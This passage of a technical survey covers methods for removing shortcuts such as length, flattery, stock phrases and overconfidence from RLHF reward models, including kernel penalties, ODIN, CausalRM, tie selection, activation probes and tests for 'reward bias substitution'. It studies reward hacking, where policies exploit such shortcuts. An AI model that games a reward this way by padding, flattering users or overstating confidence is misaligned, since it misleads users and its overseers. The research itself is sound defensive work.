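| Amazon | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 59.5 | 84.2 | 58.3 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias the most in all three collections, but on IMDB it also cut accuracy to 61% on a task with two possible answers. Low bias alone doesn't show that the penalty worked, because a classifier that guesses at random also has no concept bias. Veitch and colleagues had seen an extreme case, in which too strong a penalty made a classifier give the same answer to every input.

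The unconditional results are harder to explain. Every review comes with both answers, "positive" and "negative". A reward that uses only the concept to choose between them could give 1 to one answer and −1 to the other when the concept is present, and swap the scores when it is absent. The scores would then have the same distribution with and without the concept, so an unconditional penalty on scores would be zero. The penalty may have produced the gains on Yelp and IMDB by acting on the internal representation, or the gains may reflect variation between training runs.

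In their last experiment, Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that mention age, gender or race, and sorted them into 60 bins. They then tested the policies on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. The overall discrimination score, where lower is better, was 0.121 with the ordinary reward, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional penalty.

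The improvement came from prompts that hinted at race and gender only through a name, and mostly from lower scores for age. In those prompts, the unconditional penalty lowered the score for age from 0.261 to 0.036 but the score for race only from 0.230 to 0.213. The conditional penalty raised the score for gender from 0.181 to 0.264. Win rates on general requests changed little. But equal treatment isn't always the right target. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* includes about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details, labelled by whether those details affect the correct response.

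### Later tests

The most informative later test of the MMD penalty comes from a paper proposing a rival method. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CausalRM, which tries to separate reward-relevant information from everything else without a list of shortcuts, and compared it with an MMD penalty on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The figures below are pair accuracies. In the dialogue test, a stock opening phrase appeared in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, and in 30% of both chosen and rejected test responses.

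| Reward model | Maths, in distribution (%) | Maths, out of distribution (%) | Dialogue with phrase, in distribution (%) | Dialogue with phrase, out of distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| MMD penalty | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

Without the planted phrase, the ordinary reward model scored 70.6% on dialogue in distribution and 59.7% out of distribution, so the MMD penalty recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy in both cases. The phrase was "Sure, here is the response:", so this is evidence about an opening formula rather than flattery. On maths, the penalty targeted length and the gains were small. The results support the claim that the MMD penalty helps when developers know the shortcut in advance, although Yang and colleagues had an interest in CausalRM's success.

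Other comparisons are scarce. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) used Wang and colleagues' method as a baseline on small reward models built from BERT embeddings. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left the method out because its code wasn't public.

As of October 2026, there is no clear sign that anyone has trained a reward model with an HSIC penalty. Researchers have applied HSIC to language models for other purposes, such as in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which uses it to measure dependence between internal representations and tokens as part of a method for making a model forget particular text. A conditional version of HSIC might suit rewards better, because it could hold correctness fixed. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes one such version, which uses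 kernel regression to remove the effect of a third variable and then computes HSIC on what remains.

### Batches, bins and kernel widths

Training computes these penalties on one batch at a time, so using many bins leaves few responses in each. Wang and colleagues' length experiments used batches of 128 pairs and up to 30 bins. With 30 bins, each would hold about nine responses, or about four if chosen and rejected responses were treated separately. If each processor calculated the penalty only on its own 16 pairs, each bin would hold about one response.

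Groups this small can appear to differ greatly by chance. If scores follow a standard normal distribution in every bin, the true squared MMD is zero, but the simplest estimate with the earlier kernel averages 0.21 for groups of four. A real shift of half a standard deviation would add only 0.05. An unbiased estimate removes the average error but not the noise. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 texts and a feature with two values, for which the same calculation gives an average error below 0.002.

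Fewer bins reduce the noise but can let the reward depend on length within each bin. The reward could rise with length inside each bin and drop back at the boundary, so that every bin had the same distribution of scores. The policy would then write responses just below a boundary.

HSIC needs no bins but still needs a lot of data. *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback* (2026) bounds the estimation error, and the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. For 256 responses at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.96, far above the HSIC value of 0.089 when the reward equals the feature. Actual errors are usually much smaller than a worst-case bound, but weak dependence would still be hard to detect in an ordinary batch.

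The kernel also determines what the penalty detects. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) points out that a linear kernel misses non-linear dependence, while a Gaussian kernel needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of samples. For a batch of 256 scores, that matrix takes almost no computation compared with running a language model. The kernel's width is a bigger concern. With the width of 1 used above, the squared MMD was 0.787 for a difference in averages and 0.355 for a difference only in spread. With a width of 10, these fall to 0.010 and 0.00007, so the penalty barely detects differences in spread. Wang and colleagues mention Gaussian kernels but don't give a width.

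### Features known in advance

Like PRISM, these penalties cover only shortcuts that developers have named and measured in advance. Binning also becomes impractical with several shortcuts, because five features with five bins each give 3,125 combinations. A separate penalty for each feature avoids this but can miss a reward's dependence on a combination of features. Suppose half of responses are long, half are flattering, and the two features are independent. A reward of 1 for responses that are long or flattering but not both, and 0 otherwise, is independent of each feature alone. HSIC can detect this dependence on the combination if its kernel compares both features together.

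## How do methods without kernels remove shortcuts, and how well do they work?

The MMD and HSIC penalties add a term to the loss without changing the network or the training pairs. Other methods change the layer that produces the score, add or reweight training pairs, or correct the scores of a trained reward model. Most still need developers to identify the shortcut, though a few are designed to work without that information.

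### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs. The output $r^Q$ should capture quality and $r^L$ should capture length. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, but developers discard $r^L$ after training and optimise the policy against $r^Q$ alone. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r^Q + r^L) + \lambda_L \sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}} \Big(|\rho(r^Q,\ell)| - \rho(r^L,\ell)\Big) + \lambda_O\,|w_Q\cdot w_L|,$$

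where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in a response, $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weights of the two outputs. The middle term pushes the quality output towards zero correlation with length and the length output towards a correlation of 1. The last term keeps the two sets of weights at right angles. Both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ are 1.

The discarded output matters because length helps predict the labels. With only one output, the Bradley-Terry loss and the decorrelation penalty conflict. Adding a second lets the network capture the effect of length in $r^L$ and still fit the labels.

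ODIN's penalty is also much stronger than PRISM's. In the simple model used earlier for PRISM, fitting the labels alone gave a length coefficient of 0.2, and PRISM's penalty reduced it only to about 0.13. PRISM penalises the squared correlation, which is flat near zero and so has little effect on a small coefficient. ODIN penalises the absolute correlation separately for chosen and rejected responses, and each of these two terms has a slope of 1 however small the coefficient is. The Bradley-Terry loss has a slope of only about 0.07 in the other direction, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. Random variation between batches of 128 pairs would move the coefficient slightly away from zero, but it would stay below 0.01.

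Chen and colleagues trained the reward model from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant collection. The correlation between $r^Q$ and length on test responses was −0.03. The model was less accurate than an ordinary reward model on pairs where the longer response won (82.4% versus 86.8%) and more accurate where the shorter response won (45.4% versus 39.3%), though still below chance on the latter.

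The labellers chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Together with the figures above, this implies that the ODIN model chose it in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. So although ODIN's reward has almost no correlation with length, it favoured the longer response more often than the labellers did. Longer answers may have been better in some of these pairs. But ODIN's correlation, like PRISM's, is calculated across different prompts, so it can hide a preference for length.

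ODIN's policy tests were more thorough than PRISM's. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts against the starting model's, and the researchers plotted the policy's win score against its average answer length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies had higher win scores than the best ordinary ones, even though the ordinary policies were tuned more, including with a cap on the reward and a penalty per token. In a small study with eight college students, raters also preferred ODIN's answers to those of ordinary policies with similar average answer lengths.

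Measures during reinforcement learning were less effective. A heavier KL penalty limited how much responses grew in length, but it also kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered its win score. A per-token penalty improved the trade-off between length and win score, but by less than ODIN did.

### Separating causal from non-causal information

ODIN needs a formula for the shortcut. CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues that appeared in the previous section as a rival to the MMD penalty, doesn't. It takes the vector that the language model computes for a response and maps it to two shorter ones, a "causal" vector of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" vector of 512. The reward is a linear function of the causal vector only. Four further parts of the loss shape the split:

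- A penalty on the causal vector limits how much information it can hold.
- A similar penalty applies to the non-causal vector.
- A decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from both parts, so that information doesn't simply disappear.
- An adversary, a small extra output, learns to predict the preferred response from the non-causal vector. Training reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, which therefore learns to make the non-causal vector useless for this prediction.

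The reasoning behind the adversary has a gap, because a shortcut by definition predicts the labels in the training data. If the non-causal vector contained length, the adversary could use it to predict the labels, so training would drive length out of that vector. The decoder still needs length, so length would have to be in the causal vector, which determines the reward. The loss therefore separates features that predict the labels from features that don't, rather than quality from shortcuts. The limit on the causal vector could still help by discouraging the use of weak predictors.

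Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, if there are several environments in which the spurious features are distributed differently and the learned representation is independent of the environment. This training doesn't ensure that those conditions hold, since its loss doesn't refer to environments. As with PRISM, the support for the method is experimental.

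The experiments are fairly strong. In the dialogue test with the planted opening phrase, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of in-distribution accuracy, while CausalRM lost 1.7. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy on that test from 70.6% to 67.3%, and removing the split into two vectors lowered it to 66.8%. Average accuracies in the main results varied by no more than about half a point between runs, so both parts seem to help, whatever the reason.

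A reward model could also appear free of shortcuts because it has stopped responding to most things. To check for this, Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer in maths solutions. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model. When they replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, the score rose in 87% of cases for CausalRM and 64% for the ordinary model. So CausalRM's lower sensitivity to length came with higher sensitivity to correctness, at least in maths.

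The gains carried over to policies trained with PPO. The next table shows the share of maths problems each policy answered correctly. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier reward models that were also designed to improve the internal representation without specifying a shortcut.

| Reward model used for PPO | In distribution (%) | Out of distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9 | 80.0 |
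| Ordinary | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

CausalRM's lead over GoalRM is about one point, much less than its lead over the ordinary model. Accuracy on pairs can be misleading. InfoRM's pair accuracy was within two points of the ordinary model's, but its policy collapsed and often stopped giving the final answer in the required format. In out-of-distribution dialogue comparisons, a language model judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answers 51% of the time and the ordinary policy's 16% of the time, with ties in the rest. Two other judges gave similar results.

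CausalRM adds little cost. Training the 7-billion-parameter maths reward model took 6.5 hours instead of 6.2.

### Adding pairs that break the correlation

In the toy example at the start, two opposite rewards fitted the training pairs equally well because correctness, length and flattery always went together. Several methods add training pairs in which these features vary separately.

RRM, one of the baselines in PRISM's tests, trains the reward model on comparisons that include responses taken from other prompts. The model should prefer a response to the actual prompt over one taken from another prompt, however long or polished the latter is, and should score two responses from other prompts as a tie. This discourages the model from rewarding features that help a response win regardless of the prompt. It should do less to reduce agreement with a user's mistake, since a response taken from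 another prompt can't agree with a claim it doesn't address.

CROME makes more targeted edits. Some of its pairs differ only in an attribute that should affect the reward, and others differ only in a spurious attribute and are labeled as ties. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) takes a similar approach to length, using pairs with similar content but different lengths and pairs with similar lengths but different content.

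A tie affects the Bradley-Terry loss as if each response had won half the time. Its loss is lowest when the margin is zero, so a tie between a short and a long version of the same answer reduces the length bonus. But it may take a lot of ties. Suppose again that the longer response wins 60% of the ordinary pairs and the model can detect only length. With $t$ ties for every ordinary pair, the best bonus $m$ satisfies

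$$\sigma(m) = \frac{0.6 + 0.5t}{1+t}.$$

With no ties, the bonus is 0.41. Adding one tie per ordinary pair halves it to 0.20, and adding seven reduces it to 0.05. RRM and the counterfactual length method keep many of their extra pairs, which increases the compute needed for training.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked whether a small, well-chosen set of ties could do most of the work. Their analysis covers DPO with a simple policy whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of known features, some intended ("core") and some spurious. They measure reliance on the spurious features by $E$, the average square of what those features contribute to the margin. If a tie $j$ joins the training data with a small weight, $E$ falls at the rate

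$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1}d_j\big\rangle,$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, $m_j$ is the current margin between the tied responses and $d_j$ is the difference in their spurious features. $\nabla_s E$ is the direction in which changing the spurious weights increases $E$ fastest, and $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary pairs resist such a change once the core weights have readjusted.

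If the model already gives the two responses the same reward, then $m_j = 0$ and the tie has no effect. The inner product shows whether the tie moves the weights in a useful direction. It can be negative when $m_j$ is positive, and the tie then makes the model rely more on spurious features. For a fixed number of ties, choosing those with the largest $A_j$ gives the greatest reduction, as long as their total weight is small.

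Calculating $A_j$ for a large model takes a lot of compute, so Moya and colleagues also propose ranking ties by the size of the margin alone, which only requires scoring the responses. If the feature differences are normally distributed with a suitable covariance, the expected reduction is proportional to $m_j\tanh(m_j/2)$. The expected reduction from a tie with a margin of 2 is then about 76 times that from a tie with a margin of 0.2.

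They tested both rankings on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with artificial shortcuts whose link to the label they reversed at test time. One task was to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term determined the better hotel, while seven other fields, such as the building's age, were only correlated with quality in training. In the other task, the correct choice was always the safer of two responses, which usually contained more emojis. With 500 ties chosen by margin, accuracy on the reversed data was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. The advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the size of the pool.

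These ties were exact by construction, and ranking by margin could backfire when ties are inexact. Suppose a language model lengthens the correct answer about Canberra and introduces an error. The reward model may rightly prefer the original by a wide margin, which would put this faulty tie near the top of the ranking. Training on it would train the reward model to ignore the error. Edits to natural text often do change quality, as the earlier experiments with rewrites and paraphrases showed. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that natural data would need edits that preserve the value of a response, and their tests don't cover length or sycophancy.

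DynaCF (2026) keeps the existing pairs but gives less weight to a pair if meaning-preserving edits shift its margin. Reweighting can't add evidence that the pairs lack, and in the toy example both rewards give every training pair a margin of 2, so no choice of weights can distinguish the two rewards. The shifts also don't show which pairs to downweight if the reward is linear in length, because adding 100 words to the chosen response changes every margin by the same amount.

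### Correcting a finished reward model

Developers often use a reward model that someone else trained and that may be impractical to retrain. The simplest correction estimates how the average score changes with response length and subtracts that trend from the scores. Huang and colleagues do this with LOESS, a regression method that estimates the average score at each length from responses of similar length, so it can fit a curved trend. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* proposes a related method, FiMi-RM, which trains a small network to fit the curve and then uses the fit to train a less biased reward model.

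Both methods can correct a non-linear trend, which a fixed penalty per word can't. But a trend doesn't show why longer responses score higher. If the longer responses in the sample are also more complete, subtracting the trend removes part of the reward for completeness.

Fein and colleagues instead change the reward model's internal activations. They collect the final-layer vectors $h$ for verbose correct solutions and for concise ones, take the difference between the two averages and scale it to a length of 1. This gives a direction $p$, called a probe. They then remove the part of every new vector that lies along it:

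$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the score is a linear function of the vector, $r = w\cdot h$, the correction subtracts $(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$ from it. On the examples used to build the probe, the average vectors for verbose and concise solutions differ only along $p$, so the correction makes their average scores equal. This holds whether the original model favoured long solutions or penalised them. An individual solution's score may still change when the solution is made longer.

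The table shows the effect on GSM8K maths problems and on RewardBench 2. The gap is the model's accuracy with concise correct solutions minus its accuracy with verbose ones.

| Reward model | Accuracy with verbose solutions (%), before → after | Gap (points), before → after | RewardBench 2 (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7 → 46.6 | −34.2 → −0.8 | 26.4 → 24.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5 → 75.9 | 11.8 → 3.0 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
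| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0 → 81.4 | 13.9 → 3.1 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2 → 75.5 | 25.0 → 6.4 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7 → 69.8 | 7.5 → 5.5 | 89.4 → 89.5 |

The probe nearly closed DeBERTa's gap, but accuracy with verbose solutions fell by 37 points because it had depended on length. DeBERTa was already at chance with concise solutions, so it had little other signal to use once the length signal was removed. The newer models could judge correctness, and the correction made them better at recognising correct solutions that were long, though Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was not statistically significant.

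The same correction can improve one measure and worsen another. For the Allen Institute's model, the probe reduced the penalty on long maths solutions but raised the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44.

Probes worked well against the penalty for hedging. Before the correction, adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 23 points on average. Afterwards, it changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Results for answer position were mixed. On multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 28 points to 4, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 8.

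The effect also depends on how much of a direction is removed. Fein and colleagues built probes for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") and varied how much of each probe's direction they removed. Full removal raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing half left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

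For sycophancy, the probe did more harm than good, because a single direction for agreement can't separate helpful corrections from mistakes. On BigBench, the probe cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a wrong suggestion from 37% to 16%. But when the model had been wrong, the rate at which it accepted the user's correction also fell, from 57% to 17%. On multiple-choice maths, the Allen Institute's model accepted more wrong suggestions, up from 76% to 89%, and far fewer right ones, down from 96% to 28%.

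Fein and colleagues also compared their probes with the LOESS calibration in best-of-64 selection. On AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. Within a prompt, however, it raised the average size slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and changed the correlation from positive to negative for several models. The probes reduced the average within-prompt size to 0.04.

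The effect on the selected responses was modest. On maths problems, average accuracy was 62.1% with the original reward models, 62.8% with the probes and 61.2% with the calibration. Nearly all of the probes' gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, responses selected with the probe had a length-controlled win rate above 50% against the original selections for four models, but 46% for the Allen Institute's model.

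### Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

Probes, calibrations and ties all start from a known shortcut. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to propose candidate shortcuts. The explainer reads a prompt with two responses and describes behaviours that might explain why the reward model scores one higher. Another language model then tests each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Proposals that pass both tests become the preferred outputs in a round of DPO on the explainer.

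With this training, a 4-billion-parameter explainer's proposals passed both tests 48% of the time for one reward model, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's proposals. The tests depend on edits that change only one thing, but language models often change more when they rewrite a text.

He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model to identify six potential shortcuts: padding, polished language, repetition of the user's own details, broader scope than the user asked for, more decisive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Some of the edits are tiny. Their example of decisive wording only changes "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

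The search was not fully open-ended, because the explainer's training data included two collections of known reward hacks. Several of the six shortcuts are versions of familiar biases towards length and confidence. Someone also has to decide which of the discovered preferences are spurious, and He and colleagues used a language model to help filter them.

To remove the shortcuts, they took a set of human preference pairs, added a shortcut to the rejected response in each pair, left the chosen response unchanged, and trained the reward model further on the result. They trained control models on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on two tests of bias and on JudgeBench, a test of general ability.

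| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench (%) | JudgeBiasBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama-3 8B) | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Edited pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Edited pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork (Qwen3 1.7B) | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
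| | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Edited pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The control group, trained on ordinary data alone, is essential for measuring how much the edited pairs contributed. On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60–70% of the total gain. On JudgeBiasBench, the edited pairs produced most of the gain for the two older models, adding 5.3 and 4.4 points beyond the control. Skywork, the newest and least biased of the three, gained almost nothing from the edits, and its accuracy on RewardHackBench's sycophancy questions fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

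The edited pairs could also create the opposite bias. The edits always add the shortcut to the rejected response, so in these pairs it predicts rejection. A Bradley-Terry model can then lower its training loss by penalising decisive wording even where it is justified. Using ties, or editing the chosen response in half of the pairs, would avoid this.

### Which results are comparable

Yang and colleagues ran the closest comparison between methods that target named shortcuts and one that doesn't need a list of them. They trained ODIN, the MMD penalty and CausalRM from the same base models on the same data. ODIN reached 68.8% in distribution and 83.2% out of distribution on maths, and 66.7% and 57.5% on dialogue with the planted phrase. The MMD penalty scored within half a point of ODIN on all four tests, and CausalRM scored higher than both on all four. This comparison covers only the reward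 models. Yang and colleagues trained policies with CausalRM and other methods, but not with ODIN or the MMD penalty, so it is unclear whether those two would have produced equally good policies.

Several other, narrower comparisons are also like for like. Chen et al. compared ODIN with an ordinary reward model on the same data, using policies whose responses were the same length. Fein et al. applied the probe and the calibration to the same reward models and the same 64 responses. He et al. matched the amount of training data, and Moya et al. matched the number of ties.

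Scores from different papers can't be compared this way because the base models, data and shortcuts differ. For example, selected ties gained 17 points on hotel recommendations and CausalRM gained 11 points on a planted phrase, but these gains don't show which method is better. None of these like-for-like tests includes PRISM.

The table sets out the practical differences between the methods with results to compare.

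| Method | What developers must know in advance | Main extra cost | Shortcuts tested | Policy trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | How to measure the shortcut | A second output and two loss terms | Length; a stock phrase in later tests | Yes, with PPO and ReMax |
| CausalRM | No named shortcut | About 5% more reward model training time | Length in maths; a stock phrase | Yes, with PPO |
| RRM | No named shortcut | A larger training set | A stock phrase; length | Yes, with DPO |
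| Selective Tie Learning | An edit that changes only the shortcut | A first training run to score the ties, then a second | Irrelevant hotel details; emojis | Yes, with DPO |
| LOESS calibration | How to measure length | A regression on scored responses | Length | Yes |
| Probe removal | Examples with and without the shortcut | One small calculation per score | Length, hedging, stated confidence, answer position, sycophancy | No, best-of-N only |
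| RewardExplainer | Which discovered behaviours are spurious | Training an explainer, many rewrites and further reward model training | Six discovered behaviours, through two bias benchmarks | No |

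## How can one tell whether a shortcut was removed or replaced by another?

A length penalty favours anything that makes a response shorter. "It's probably Sydney, but I'm not certain" has more words than "It's Sydney", so the penalty scores the confident version of this wrong answer higher. A policy trained with this penalty might write shorter responses and also stop expressing doubt. If developers then checked only response length, they would conclude that the correction had worked.

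Lamparth and colleagues call the replacement of one shortcut by another "reward bias substitution." To detect it, developers have to train a policy or select responses with both the corrected and uncorrected reward models, then compare the two sets of responses for quality and for features that the correction didn't target.

### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the best policies for the original and corrected rewards under the same $\beta$ and reference policy. The classification depends on whether the true reward changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes.

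| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Success with side effects is easy to mistake for full success because the responses do improve. If this happens, the next round of training starts with a bias that nobody has noticed.

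Overcorrection can happen because a correction subtracts too much or because the feature carried useful information. To find out which, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several partial corrections. For example, if removing half of the length term gives a better policy than removing none, the full correction subtracted too much. If no partial correction helps, the feature was probably useful.

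### Why a fixed test set can't distinguish them

Benchmarks such as RewardBench test a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection.

The proof extends the exponential tilt to several features. Suppose the features are jointly normal in the reference policy's responses, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\Sigma_{jk}$ be the correlation between features $j$ and $k$. If the reward gives feature $k$ a weight of $c_k$, the average of feature $j$ under the best policy is

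$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \Sigma_{jk}\,c_k.$$

Let length be feature 1, with weight $a$. Removing length from the reward changes the average of feature $j$ by $-\Sigma_{1j}\,a/\beta$. With $a = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a correlation of −0.3 between length and confidence, the policy's confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations. The formula doesn't include the reward's weight on confidence, so in this simple model confidence would rise even if that weight were zero. Lamparth and colleagues instead describe substitution as optimisation pressure moving to another feature.

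The proof uses three features: length, a second shortcut and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. The features are independent in the audit set. With $\beta = 1$, the table shows four reference policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features.

| Correlation of length with second shortcut | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second shortcut | Change in quality | Outcome |
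|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit set are the same in all four cases, so every accuracy, win rate or correlation calculated from the audit set is the same too. Neither more test questions nor the true reward of every audit response would help tell the cases apart.

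The definition of substitution counts any change in the second shortcut, up or down. In both cases where the second shortcut changes, it becomes less common, which few people would call substitution. If the correlation with the second shortcut were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the shortcut would become more common and quality would change by the same amounts, so the theorem also holds for substitution in the ordinary sense.

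Normal distributions and linear rewards only simplify the calculation. The essential assumption is that the audit responses don't come from the reference policy. If they did, a developer who knew $\beta$ could weight each response in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$ and estimate how the optimised policy would behave. This works well only for mild optimisation. When optimisation shifts the mean of a normally distributed feature by two standard deviations, 10,000 weighted responses are about as informative as 180 from the optimised policy, and at three standard deviations they are about as informative as one.

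The theorem shows that a fixed test set can't certify success, but it doesn't show that corrections usually fail or give a probability for any of the four outcomes. A benchmark can still expose a fault in a reward model, as RM-Bench does when a model scores below chance on Hard pairs.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the spread of the scores, which affect the policy in the same way as a change in $\beta$. Removing a shortcut can even increase the spread. For example, if length has a weight of 0.5, the other two features have weights of 1, and length's correlations with them are −0.6 and −0.4, removing the length term raises the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation before and after a correction.

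### What would be enough

A companion theorem states that developers can identify the outcome by measuring how true reward and the average of every other spurious feature on their list change between the two optimised policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which use these same quantities. The theorem also applies to DPO, since the comparison needs only the two policies.

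Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two reference policies from different model families. They suggest measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and judging quality by a method that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.

Nobody observes the true reward, so any such test needs a stand-in, such as factual accuracy or human ratings. The list of features is also never complete, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a good result shows only that no other measured feature replaced the shortcut. They also compare only averages, so they would miss a policy that became very flattering in half of its responses and unusually blunt in the rest.

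Small samples also make it easier to claim that a correction had no side effects. By default, Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as real only if it is larger than its statistical uncertainty, so a noisy measurement of sycophancy is more likely to count as "no change" than a precise one. They also offer a threshold based on effect size, which avoids this problem. Measuring many features raises the opposite risk of detecting changes that aren't real. With ten independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

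The result can also depend on which responses developers use to estimate the correction. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the reward falls with length among very short responses and rises with length among average ones. A linear correction estimated from the short responses adds a bonus for length and raises true reward by 0.14, while one estimated from the average responses subtracts a bonus and lowers true reward by 0.10. The original reward and the reference policy are the same in both cases.

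### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. For each penalty, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps.

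| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

With the larger penalty, responses were 34 tokens shorter than with no penalty, and accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions barely changed. But on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, accuracy fell by 15 points while the model's stated probability of being right rose slightly. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one also fell, from 72% to 65%, where 50% would mean confidence carried no information.

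In the control run, which had no penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their starting values. The damage therefore came from adding the penalty, not from reinforcement learning with this reward model in general.

The evidence that the policy became less accurate is stronger than the evidence that it moved to a new shortcut. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. About four-fifths of that increase came from lower accuracy, and the rest came from a small but statistically significant rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because they count confidence as a spurious feature. Without that rise, they would have had to call it overcorrection or find another feature that had changed.

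They didn't test whether the policy's scores had come to depend more on confidence, or whether the policy refused to answer more often, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the larger penalty was wide, from 29% to 52%, and the changes under the smaller penalty were at or below the threshold of significance.

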